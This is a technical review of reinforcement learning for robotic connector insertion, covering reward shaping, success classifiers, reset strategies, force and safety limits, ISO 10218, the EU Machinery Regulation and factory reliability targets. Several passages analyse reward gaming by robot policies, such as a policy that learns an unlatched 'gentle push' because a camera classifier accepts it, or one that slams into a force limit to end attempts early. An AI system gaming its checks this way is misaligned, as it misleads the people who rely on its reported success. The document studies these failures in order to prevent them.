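A sparse reward is given only for completing the task, while a shaped reward is also given for progress. Shaping helps a robot that would otherwise almost never receive a reward, but it can make an unfinished task more rewarding than a finished one. Suppose seating a plug gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every step with the plug within 1 mm of its final depth gives another 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99 and twenty decisions a second, a policy that holds the plug just short of its final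 depth for ten seconds receives a discounted total of about 4.3, compared with 1 for seating it immediately.

The engineer can avoid this by rewarding changes in progress. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure how close state $s$ is to completion, and let the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

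If the engineer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of every attempt, the extra reward over the attempt totals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the attempt began. The extra reward then guides learning without changing which policy is best.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless considered shaped rewards slow to design and, for some complex tasks, infeasible, so their HIL-SERL system rewards only completion.

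### Detecting success on a real robot

The simplest success test uses only the robot's joint sensors. An engineer guides the arm to the finished position once, and a program rewards any attempt that ends close enough to it. This works if the socket stays fixed and the plug can't move in the gripper. If the plug slips back 5 mm between the fingers, the tool reaches its target while the plug is still partly outside the socket, and the program rewards the failed attempt.

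HIL-SERL uses an image classifier to score attempts at 11 of its 12 tasks. The operator steers the arm through the task and presses a button when it is complete, which produces about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. A small pretrained network then learns from these images to tell success from failure. The classifiers labelled 95 to 99 per cent of test images correctly. For the twelfth task, whipping a block out of a toy tower, a person scored every attempt.

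Even a small error rate matters when a classifier checks many images per attempt, and an attempt to insert a memory module can contain 100 images. If the classifier accepted 1 per cent of failure images at random, about 63 per cent of failed attempts of that length would contain at least one false success. Real errors cluster in states that look like success, and reinforcement learning steers the policy towards any state that earns a reward, including these.

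### How a false positive teaches the wrong behaviour

Consider a connector with a clip that snaps shut at the very end of the push. A gentle push brings the plug to almost the right depth but leaves it unlatched. A firm push closes the clip, but it takes longer and sometimes tilts the plug. The classifier can't see the clip, so it accepts both results. The figures below are invented, with the same discount as before:

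| Behaviour | Time | Classifier accepts | Clip closes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 2 s | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Firm push | 3 s | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.50 |

Training therefore selects the gentle push. The recorded success rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent, but the number of latched connectors falls from 90 to zero.

A moderately better classifier may not prevent this, because the policy can hold the plug still until the classifier accepts one image. If the classifier's errors were independent between images, the gentle push would still earn the higher return if the classifier accepted more than about one in 30 images of an unlatched plug. The true threshold is higher because successive images of a still plug look alike, but small movements can change the image enough to give the policy another chance. The opposite error, rejecting a latched plug, mostly slows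 learning.

Luo and colleagues dealt with such errors by collecting more images of the cases the classifier got wrong. A physical test is more reliable when images do not show whether an attempt succeeded. For example, the robot can tug lightly on the plug after each insertion, which pulls it out only if it has not latched.

### The objective gap

*Physical AI* uses the term objective gap for cases in which success in simulation is not success in reality. Its example is a part that a simulator counts as inserted because the depth is correct, although it would come loose in a physical fixture. For a given policy, the gap can be expressed as

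$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{obj}}(\pi) = \Pr(\text{the success test accepts the result}) - \Pr(\text{the result is good}).$$

Such errors are likely in simulation because engineers tend to base the success test on what the simulator provides. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes a similar "reward gap" and attributes part of it to this habit. Depth is easy to read from a simulator, but many simulators of rigid parts don't model a clip closing.

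The objective gap can stay hidden even in careful tests on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap using the same reward function in simulation and on the robot. If that function accepts unlatched plugs, a policy can score 95 per cent in both without latching any connector, and the performance gap will be zero. Simulating friction more accurately would not help. *Physical AI* recommends checking the success test against physical outcomes, then correcting the reward and relabelling the data. An off-policy algorithm can learn from the relabelled attempts without the robot repeating them.

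### Learning without resets

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, removed manual resets, hand-written rewards and sensors on the objects together. Their robot was a three-fingered hand with a camera. They first used a simulated task, moving a loose three-pronged object to a target position, to find out why learning failed when all three were removed.

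Given the object's exact position and a hand-written reward, an existing algorithm reached the required accuracy during training after about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without. When learning from images, it needed 800,000 steps with resets and never reached that accuracy without them. Policies trained without resets did well during training but poorly in tests from other starting positions. The object had spent most of its time near the target, so the policies had hardly practised bringing it there from anywhere else.

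Zhu and colleagues added a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and is trained to reconstruct the image from that list. They also added a second policy that disturbs the scene. The task policy and the disturbing policy take turns, each running for the same fixed number of steps. The disturbing policy's reward is the error of a network that predicts the output of a second, fixed network. This error is larger on images unlike those seen before, so the policy is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

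A classifier supplied the task reward. A person collected 200 images of the finished task in under an hour, and the classifier learned to distinguish them from the states the robot produced. It kept learning during practice, so new near-misses became examples of failure.

In simulation, only the complete system solved all three test tasks. A rival method that learned to return the object to a chosen position solved the easier ones, but its results on the loose object depended heavily on the position chosen. On the real hand, without the image compression, the system learned unattended to turn a valve and to slide beads along a rod. One task took about 5 hours and the other about 17, after which the system succeeded from nearly all of eight starting positions.

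Neither real object could fall off the table, because the valve only turned and the beads only slid. Success meant stopping within 15 degrees or 2 cm of the target, a much looser tolerance than insertion requires. In a companion article, Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) say they were aiming for unstructured places such as homes, and contrast these with assembly lines, where engineers can control the surroundings. A factory has less reason to do without fixtures and sensors, since its integrator installs them anyway.

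### Fixtures, reverse tasks and spare parts

The most common way to avoid manual resets is to pair a task with its reverse. For example, the robot inserts a plug and then pulls it out, so each task ends where the other starts. A short scripted motion is enough to remove a rigid plug. According to the training settings for HIL-SERL, scripted motions reset seven of the 12 tasks and a person reset the other five, which included pressing a cable into a clip, mounting the dashboard panel and fitting the timing belt.

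A pair of tasks stops working when a failure leaves the parts in a state where neither task can start. Engineers can make this rarer with a second robot or with sloping trays, so that dropped parts roll back within reach. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which another arm picked up the balls that a robot hand dropped during training. A reset that always restores the same position also narrows what the policy learns, so Luo and colleagues varied the tool's starting position and periodically put parts back in a fixture and gripped them again.

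Making the reset easier can change the task. Luo and colleagues counted a memory module as inserted when it was fully in its slot but before the locks had closed, because a locked module is harder to remove. They note that an extra push can close the locks, and the computer did start after the robot had assembled it, but the 100 successes in 100 attempts were for insertion without closing the locks.

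Resets also wear parts out. The memory policy practised for 32,000 steps in attempts of at most 100 steps, so it made at least 320 attempts. If half of them ended in an insertion and each slot was rated for 50 insertions, training would need at least four slots. A worn slot may also grip less firmly, so the policy practises on an easier task than in production. Glued joints, rivets and some clips can't be taken apart undamaged, so every success uses up a part. Cheap dummy parts reduce the cost but may behave differently from the real ones.

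### Using large models to score and reset

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoid most resets by changing the task instead of the scene. Their method, FIND, starts from a pretrained vision-language-action model, which stays frozen while a small residual policy learns to correct it. The robot had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. Before each attempt, a general-purpose model that can interpret images identifies which tasks are possible in the scene as it stands. A program then favours the tasks that the robot does badly, giving task $i$ the weight

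$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is its success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum. If two tasks are possible and their success rates are 90 and 40 per cent, the program picks the second 86 per cent of the time. After the attempt, the image model compares pictures taken before and after and decides whether it succeeded.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts without any human scoring. A person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average:

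- in 21 cases an object had landed in an awkward position;
- in seven, objects were hard to separate;
- in two, an object was out of reach.

The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. One person could therefore look after several robots, but could not leave them overnight.

The average success rate over five runs, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. The final rate was 70.4 per cent when scored by the image model, so the policy had probably not learned to exploit the model's scoring mistakes. On a separate test of 100 pairs of pictures, the chosen model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no errors, and four others got 95 to 98 right. However, these tasks have outcomes that are easy to see, and the policy is still far from factory reliability. People had also recorded 400 demonstrations before practice began. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to tasks whose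 end states offer nothing useful to do next.

*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, a system in which a robot practises the steps at which its pretrained policy fails. A person identifies these steps and specifies for each where an attempt may start, which movements the robot may adjust and what counts as success. Language-model coding agents then write programs that detect the start, check for success and reset the scene, and people review the programs' outputs on labelled examples. The programs run as ordinary code during practice.

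When the robot picks up LEGO bricks, the program counts an attempt as a success only if the robot lifts the brick at least 5 cm and holds it for a second, and recent camera images confirm the grip. The robot then lowers the brick, releases it and starts again, so nobody has to score attempts or reset the scene. The share of bricks sorted within the time limit rose from 54 to 82 per cent after 17 minutes of practice.

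People still had to help when the robot practised putting earbuds into a charging case. A seated earbud looks like one merely resting on the case, so a person checked the program's labels. The robot could not pull out a seated earbud or recover one from the floor. The success rate on the whole task quadrupled, but only to about 40 per cent.

On the third task, unplugging a network cable and plugging it into another router, successes rose from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts after 29 minutes of practice. Three other reinforcement-learning methods, given the same practice time and relying on people to score attempts and reset the scene, succeeded in 4, 13 and 14 out of 20. The practice times leave out physical resets and pauses for computation, so they understate how long the station was occupied.

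Repeated resets to the same point were also a problem with the earbuds, where the learned corrections tended to fit one position of the case and fail in others. Su and colleagues had to retrain the policies by sampling from all past attempts, with a preference for successes.

NVIDIA had agents write a longer reset for its ENPIRE project. The program finds a graphics card and its slot in the camera images, grips the card, uses the motor torque to check the grip, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position.

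| Training | Scoring | Restoring the scene | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, memory module | image classifier | scripted motion | five minutes of labelled images, 20 demonstrations, constant supervision |
| Zhu and colleagues, valve and beads | classifier that keeps learning | second policy disturbs the scene | 200 images, under an hour |
| Fang and colleagues, eight tasks | image model | a different task, or a person | 400 demonstrations, 30 recoveries in six hours |
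| Su and colleagues, LEGO | program | program | specification and review |
| Su and colleagues, earbuds | program, checked by a person | program or a person | specification, review, label checks and some resets |

### What a production line already provides

On a running line, a conveyor or feeder brings a new part for every cycle and takes the finished one away. Every cycle yields an attempt with no added reset time, nobody has to pull the plug out again, and no socket goes through hundreds of insertions. But the fixtures present each part in nearly the same place, so a policy that learns only from production may never practise recovering from a large offset. Starting the tool from varied positions provides some of that practice but makes each cycle slightly longer.

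Quality inspection can score the attempts. An electrical test detects an unlatched connector better than a camera does if the loose contact interrupts the circuit, and the factory already pays for the test. The result may arrive several stations later, but an off-policy algorithm can store the attempt and add the reward afterwards if the line records which unit each attempt produced. When several stations could have caused a fault, the test alone won't identify which one did. Some inspections cover only a sample of units, and others miss damage such as an overstressed pin.

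The remaining problem is failed attempts. A jammed plug stops the station until someone clears it, and a half-finished unit must be reworked or scrapped. At 600 units a shift, a policy that fails on 20 per cent of them produces 120 failures, while one that fails on 1 per cent produces six. Early training, when failures are most frequent, therefore still needs either a separate station with its own way of resetting the scene or a base controller that already succeeds nearly every time.

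## Keeping people, parts and machines safe while a robot learns

A robot's failed attempt may require only a reset, or it may bend a pin, damage the arm or injure someone. Safety means avoiding such harm, while reliability is how often the robot completes the task and robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions change. A policy that retreats at the slightest touch is safe but may never insert a plug. A policy that seats 999 out of 1,000 plugs and cracks the circuit board under the last one is reliable, but the factory may still consider it unsafe if the board is expensive.

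People, parts and the robot need different protection. A fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened protects people but not the socket inside the fence. A 30-newton push is harmless to the palm of a hand but can flatten the pins of a misaligned plug. The robot's weak points are its gears, force sensor and gripper fingers, which are damaged most when the arm runs into a fixture.

Safety is also harder to achieve during training than afterwards. A learning robot has to explore, and its policy keeps changing, so a safety test gives little assurance about the policy running an hour later. When training ends, engineers can freeze the policy and test it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, in their 2019 list of challenges, call for safety in both phases, but several of the algorithms they describe provide it only after training. These algorithms violate the safety limits while they learn, which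 on a physical station means broken parts.

### Putting limits into the learning problem

An engineer can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but must then decide how many seconds of cycle time a newton of force is worth. The constrained Markov decision process avoids this by keeping harm separate from reward:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le V_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

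Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $C_k(\pi)$ is the expected cost of type $k$ over an attempt, and $V_k$ is the limit on that cost. One cost might be the peak contact force and another the time the tool spends outside its workspace.

A common way to solve the problem gives each limit a price $\lambda_k$ and trains the policy on

$$J(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big(C_k(\pi) - V_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

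The algorithm increases the penalty on force while the force is above its limit and reduces it when the force is below. This sets the trade-off between force and time automatically, but the penalty increases only after the robot has exceeded the limit.

The constraint also applies to an average, which says little about any single attempt. Suppose the limit on average peak force is 10 newtons. If 99 attempts peak at 5 newtons and one at 500, the average is 9.95, so the policy satisfies the constraint and has destroyed a socket. An average limit $V$ on a cost $c$ that is never negative guarantees only that

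$$\Pr(c \ge x) \le \frac{V}{x}.$$

If the average force is limited to 10 newtons, up to one attempt in ten may reach 100 newtons. Limiting the share of attempts that exceed a set force is stricter but still permits some high-force attempts. If at most 1 per cent of attempts may exceed 20 newtons, four attempts in a training session of 400 may do so.

Safety limits can also be difficult to write down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that operators often take these limits for granted and never specify them, and that violations are rare in the logs of a working system. If a conventional program never pressed harder than 8 newtons, its logs contain no information about what happens at 30. The researchers recommend counting violations of each limit separately, in both training and operation, because a single total could hide violations that are rare but serious.

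One variant trains a single policy for many limits, so the user can choose a limit after training. FORGE works similarly, taking the maximum force as an input. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of manipulation research, cites this approach as reducing failures when contact is very uncertain.

### Filters that alter unsafe commands

Enforcing safety limits at every moment requires checking each command. A safety filter sits between the policy and the controller, passes on commands it classes as safe, and changes the others as little as possible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work in which a safety layer of this kind let a policy learn a task with no violations.

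Many filters use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may shrink quickly. Near the boundary it may shrink only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. If the policy's command $u_\pi$ fails the test, the filter sends the closest command that passes:

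$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Suppose the tool's target position must stay above a plane just over a clamp. Let $h$ be its height above the plane and $u$ its downward speed, so that $\dot{h} = -u$ and the condition becomes $u \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the filter allows up to 100 mm per second at a height of 50 mm, so a policy's request for 80 mm per second passes unchanged. The filter cuts the same request to 20 mm per second at 10 mm and to 2 mm per second at 1 mm. If the policy keeps requesting 80 mm per second from a starting height of 40 mm, the target is 5.4 mm above the plane after one second and 0.7 mm after two, and it never crosses the plane.

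The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's model. If a technician fits a taller clamp that reaches 3 mm above the plane and nobody updates the filter, the arm's target position can end up 3 mm inside the metal. An arm under impedance control with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre would press on the clamp with at most 1.5 newtons. A conventional arm that holds its position with an effective stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre would press with up to 300 newtons.

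A boundary in space cannot protect a socket, because the plug has to touch it. The filter can limit force instead, with $h = F_{\max} - F$. When the target moves into a surface at speed $v$, the force rises at a rate $K_c v$, where $K_c$ is the combined stiffness of arm and part, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(F_{\max} - F)}{K_c}.$$

With a force limit of 10 newtons, a current force of 6 newtons and $\alpha = 10$ per second, the maximum speed is 80 mm per second if the stiffness $K_c$ is 500 newtons per metre, and 0.4 mm per second if it is 100,000. If the filter assumed the lower stiffness when the higher one was correct, the force could rise at 8,000 newtons per second and reach the limit in half a millisecond.

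Impedance control makes this error much less likely. The arm and the part act like two springs in a row, and their combined stiffness cannot exceed that of the softer one. An engineer who sets the controller to 500 newtons per metre can use that value in the filter for any part. If the part is soft, the filter is just more conservative than necessary. With a stiff arm, the combined stiffness depends on the part, so the engineer has to measure it or guess.

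### Limits that laboratories use

Studies that train connector policies on real robots use simpler limits. *SERL* (2024), the software package that HIL-SERL extends, includes an impedance controller designed for contact tasks. HIL-SERL adopted it and limits the reference, which is the target position the controller pulls towards. If the target can never be more than a distance $\Delta$ from the tool, the spring force can never exceed

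$$F_{\text{spring}} \le K \Delta .$$

The cap holds no matter how far into the table the policy sets its target. The cap belongs in the fast control loop because the policy runs too slowly to enforce it. In *InsertAnything*, for example, the policy updates its target 15 times a second, while the impedance controller runs 1,000 times a second.

A limited reference bounds steady pressure but not the knock at first touch, which comes from the arm's moving mass. For a mass $m$ that hits a surface of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$, the peak force is roughly

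$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx v\sqrt{m k}.$$

An effective mass of 4 kg moving at 50 mm per second produces about 32 newtons when it hits a rigid surface with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. At 5 mm per second, it produces about 3 newtons. Rubber fingers and plastic housings reduce these forces.

Speed limits matter as much as force limits. In their moving-socket training, Luo and colleagues began with a small velocity range so that the untrained policy would not damage the robot or its surroundings, then widened it exponentially up to a maximum. The policy therefore makes its worst mistakes at low speed. However, success at one speed does not prove that the next is safe, because doubling the speed doubles the peak force of a collision and the critic has no data on the faster actions.

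Luo and colleagues also ended attempts early when the tool left its workspace and, in the key-and-lock task, when the force or torque passed a threshold set to protect the key. This rule can backfire if the reward includes a time penalty. Suppose the robot loses 0.01 points per step and a hopeless attempt would last 200 steps. It loses 2 points by waiting for the timeout but only 0.2 by slamming into the force limit after 20 steps, so it learns to hit the limit. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem because their reward was one for success and zero otherwise. Engineers who want a time penalty can subtract the penalty for the remaining steps when a limit ends the attempt.

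The operator who supervises HIL-SERL's training is another safeguard, but people react too slowly to stop a contact force that builds up in milliseconds. If a person takes 0.3 seconds to respond, a tool moving at 50 mm per second travels another 15 mm. Operators mainly prevent mistakes that develop slowly, such as a cable wrapping round the gripper.

HIL-SERL does not use the limited reference for its fastest tasks, whipping a block out of a toy tower and flipping an object in a pan. In these tasks the policy commands forces directly, because the arm has to accelerate hard. Another study counted the damage caused by direct force commands.

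### How much breaks

*Models Matter*, by Voigt and Haddadin, reports two years of experiments on 22 real insertion tasks, including power plugs, USB connectors, keys and socket wrenches. The researchers trained policies from scratch with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. Each run lasted 500 attempts, and they repeated every configuration three times. Some policies set the arm's velocity, which an impedance controller turned into motion, while others set the force directly.

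Force policies with a scaled-up range of actions caused the most damage. SAC damaged or destroyed 26 objects at this level and PPO 31, which is one object for every two or three training runs. Scaling also raised the force policies' average success from 7.5 to 27.0 per cent. The velocity policies reached 29.1 per cent at the same level, so the force policies broke more objects without succeeding more often on average. Voigt and Haddadin did not run the next level of force control across all the tasks because it destroyed too many parts.

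Their own method caused no damage beyond normal wear. It divides an insertion into fixed phases, runs each under impedance control, and learns only 33 numerical settings on the real robot. It solved all 22 tasks, though it needs to be given the target position. The contrast shows how much the controller matters, but not that reinforcement learning must cause damage, because the PPO and SAC policies had to discover insertion by themselves. Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL policies with demonstrations, human corrections and limits on the controller's reference, and the motherboard they trained on still booted after the robot had assembled it.

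Training in simulation breaks no real parts or machines, so the only remaining concern is the force that the finished policy applies. *InsertAnything* measured this force in tests on a hexagonal hole. When the researchers gave the policies a hole position that was off by 2 to 3 mm, the mean peak force was 3.25 newtons without force feedback and 2.71 with it. The policy without force feedback still pressed gently, probably because its commands went through a compliant controller. Force feedback also prevented some failures in which the peg tilted in the gripper.

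### Is a compliant controller enough?

Luo and colleagues left safety out of their criteria because they expected a compliant controller to provide it in the "last inch" of an insertion. They make the argument in a footnote, and spelled out it is:

1. In the last stage, the tool is already close to the socket and needs only small movements.
2. The controller limits the contact force, whatever the policy commands.
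3. Forces below that limit harm neither the parts nor the robot.
4. The factory's arm can run such a controller.
5. Nobody is close enough to be hurt.
6. The last stage of insertion therefore needs no separate safety criterion.

It is reasonable to assume that insertion involves only small movements, which also keep impacts weak. The force limit holds if the controller limits its reference and the policy cannot bypass that limit. The force policies of Voigt and Haddadin did bypass it.

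It is much less certain that small forces are harmless. Luo and colleagues recorded few failures on standard connectors, and most involved the USB connector, whose socket contains a loosely held metal part that hard contact can shift. They planned to look for ways to encourage gentler insertion, which suggests that the controller alone had not made it gentle enough. In HIL-SERL, slightly too much force tilted the memory module in the gripper, and too little left it unseated.

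A limit on contact force has to be at least as high as the force needed to seat the part. If a plug takes 40 newtons to seat, a controller that permits 40 newtons also lets the robot press that hard on a misaligned pin. An engineer can keep the limit low until the plug has entered the socket, then raise it, but this requires a reliable sign that the plug has entered. For a shallow connector, that sign may be a fraction of a millimetre of depth.

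Luo and colleagues acknowledge that many factory arms fail the fourth premise. In a footnote, they call the lack of compliant industrial robots a significant obstacle that their study does not address. They used a KUKA iiwa, which measures the torque in its joints. Most industrial arms are built to hold their position, and engineers have to add compliance with a wrist force sensor and admittance control. Such an arm keeps moving after contact until the controller has processed the force measurement. If that takes 10 milliseconds at 50 mm per second, the tool travels another 0.5 mm. An arm with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre would then press with 50 newtons, compared with 0.25 newtons for an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre.

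A spring mount between the arm and the gripper is a cheaper remedy. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, it would reduce those 50 newtons to about 2.4. But a 1 kg gripper would hang about 2 mm lower on the mount and swing after quick movements, so the arm would lose some of the accuracy that factories buy it for.

The assumption about people holds only behind a fence, because the last inch is a small part of the cycle and the arm moves farther and faster to fetch the next plug. The claim is therefore sound for a compliant arm handling sturdy parts in a closed cell. A stiff arm or a fragile connector needs further measures to protect the parts, and an open cell needs separate limits to protect people.

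### What ISO 10218 requires near people

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the new edition replaces the 2011 one, sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and incorporates requirements for robots that work alongside people. Part 2 covers the complete cell throughout its life, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), so it also applies to a robot that is still training in its production cell.

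Part 2 limits the force and pressure of contact between robots and people. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, it distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot get away, from transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move aside. The force limits mostly matter for broad surfaces such as the arm, and the pressure limits matter for sharp edges on tools and workpieces.

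The approach comes from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* notes that the specification lists limits for 29 parts of the body. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, its guiding principle is that accidental contact must not load the body beyond the onset of pain. The specification also forbids sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface.

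In assembly, the limit on pressure is harder to meet than the limit on force. A robot that presses a 2 cm² rubber pad against a hand with 5 newtons exerts 2.5 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses with the bare 1 mm² pin of a plug instead, the same force produces 500 newtons per square centimetre. A controller setting that protects the socket may therefore still injure a finger caught between plug and socket. The engineer has to assess the part in the gripper as well as the arm, and repeat the assessment when the product changes.

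Integrators turn these limits into maximum speeds. In the 2025 study *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, researchers measured collision forces with a dedicated instrument while a safety controller stopped the arm whenever the external torque on any of its seven joints passed 20 newton-metres. They then chose speeds that kept the measured forces within the clamping limits.

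A stop of this kind is too coarse to protect a connector, because a torque of 20 newton-metres corresponds to a push of 40 newtons half a metre from the joint and 100 newtons at 20 cm. Protecting parts and protecting people therefore call for different mechanisms. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that a learning system should not rely on a fallback controller that takes over when the policy breaks a limit. They are right about fragile parts, because the fallback acts too late. For people, relying on a separate safety controller is easier to defend. Such a controller can be simple enough to verify while limiting the arm's speed and workspace, and the safety case then does not depend on what the policy has learned.

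### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law makes a similar distinction between learned behaviour and learned safety functions. Regulation 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The regulation covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that comes from machine learning.

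Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A network that slows the arm when it detects people in a camera image would count as such a safety component, but a policy that inserts plugs would not, provided that something else keeps people safe.

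The Regulation gives no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The ordinary meaning suggests a system that keeps changing in use, which would exclude a network that engineers train once and then freeze. But Intertek warns that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume, so a manufacturer that uses a frozen network to perform a safety function would be unwise to count on an exemption.

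Annex III of the Regulation also sets requirements for self-evolving control systems more generally. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. Fixed workspace bounds outside the policy's control are an obvious way to meet the first requirement.

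Until July 2026, the EU AI Act listed machinery among the products to which its requirements for high-risk AI would apply directly, in addition to the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

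The requirements will cover high-risk systems that are machinery or safety components of machinery. The amended Act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Systems meant only for automation or better performance do not fulfil a safety function. An insertion policy should therefore fall outside the definition if its failure cannot endanger anyone, which again depends on independent protection. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, though its essential requirements still apply. In the meantime, high-risk systems that meet harmonised standards written for the AI Act will also count as meeting the machinery requirements.

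### Can a policy that keeps learning stay certified?

Whether a change to the policy requires a new safety assessment depends mainly on what the policy controls. If a separate safety controller enforces the station's speed limits, workspace bounds and emergency stops, and the assessment assumes the worst movement that these allow, the policy can change every day without affecting the assessment. The bounds must be tight enough to be safe for any policy, including a bad one, and this may slow the robot down.

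The Machinery Regulation seems to allow this arrangement. A change to an installed machine is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to need significant new protective measures. Such a modification requires a new conformity assessment. Learning within limits that the manufacturer documented from the start should not count as a substantial modification. Widening the robot's range of actions beyond those limits to gain speed may count as one, in which case the factory would take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

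A learned component that performs a safety function is much harder to keep certified while it learns. The outside assessor examines one version of the network, and an updated version could miss a person whom the assessed one detected. Under the AI Act, systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the first assessment covered. However, that rule is in Article 43, which the Commission does not have to carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Until the new requirements appear, it is safer to freeze such a component after assessment.

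Certification for human safety also does not cover damage to the product. A policy that learns to seat plugs 0.3 seconds faster by pressing harder may stay within every safety limit for people and still crack solder joints that fail a year later. Changing a network's weights can alter the robot's whole behaviour, so engineers should not treat an update as routine tuning, even though weights are numeric parameters like the speeds and forces they retune on a certified station.

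A factory can avoid most of these problems by separating learning from production. The station runs a frozen policy and records its attempts. An off-policy algorithm trains a new version from those records elsewhere, and engineers test that version before installing it. The robot then improves in steps, perhaps monthly, and the factory always knows which version made which unit. However, the robot cannot adapt as quickly as it might with continual learning, for example when a new batch of plugs starts to jam under the tested policy.

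## How reliable a factory robot must be and how to show it

Before installing a new version of a policy, engineers have to decide how often it may fail and how many test attempts would show that it stays within that limit. Both depend on the speed of the station, because a failure rate that looks tiny in a laboratory can mean several stoppages a day on a fast line.

### From success rate to stoppages

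The success rate $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Together with the cycle time $c$, it determines the time between stoppages, which is the average running time from one halt that needs a person to the next. If every failed attempt halts the station,

$$T_{\text{stop}} = \frac{c}{1-p}.$$

A station with a ten-second cycle makes 360 attempts an hour. At 99 per cent success it stops about every 17 minutes. At 99.9 per cent it stops every 2.8 hours, at 99.99 per cent every 28 hours, and at 99.999 per cent every 278 hours, which is more than 11 days of nonstop work.

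Stoppages also slow production. If a person needs $r$ seconds to clear each one, a cycle of $c$ seconds with success rate $p$ takes $c + (1-p)\,r$ seconds on average. With two minutes per stoppage, a ten-second cycle averages 11.2 seconds at 99 per cent success, which cuts output by about a tenth. At 99.9 per cent it averages 10.1 seconds.

If an assembly has ten independent steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 90 per cent of the time, because the success rates multiply. For the sequence to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent.

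The time between stoppages can also overstate a robot's reliability. If a robot fails to latch a plug and doesn't detect the error, it keeps running and passes the faulty unit down the line.

### What factories ask for

The car maker that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed required seven years of nonstop work. That is about 22 million ten-second cycles, so a policy that succeeded in 99.999 per cent of them would still stop the station about 220 times.

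Robot makers claim between 40,000 and 100,000 hours between failures, according to Sickler (2019) in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*. Those figures cover only the robot, and Sickler adds that complete work cells may not be as reliable as their users want. With a ten-second cycle, a policy that succeeds 99.999 per cent of the time would stop the station about 144 times in 40,000 hours, while a robot rated at 40,000 hours would break down about once.

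A US standard from ANSI (1992) sets minimum acceptance tests for newly built industrial robots, but the tests cover only the machine, not any learned skill. A robot must run long enough to expose early defects and then pass a performance check. The standard was meant to replace the many different tests that buyers had written for themselves.

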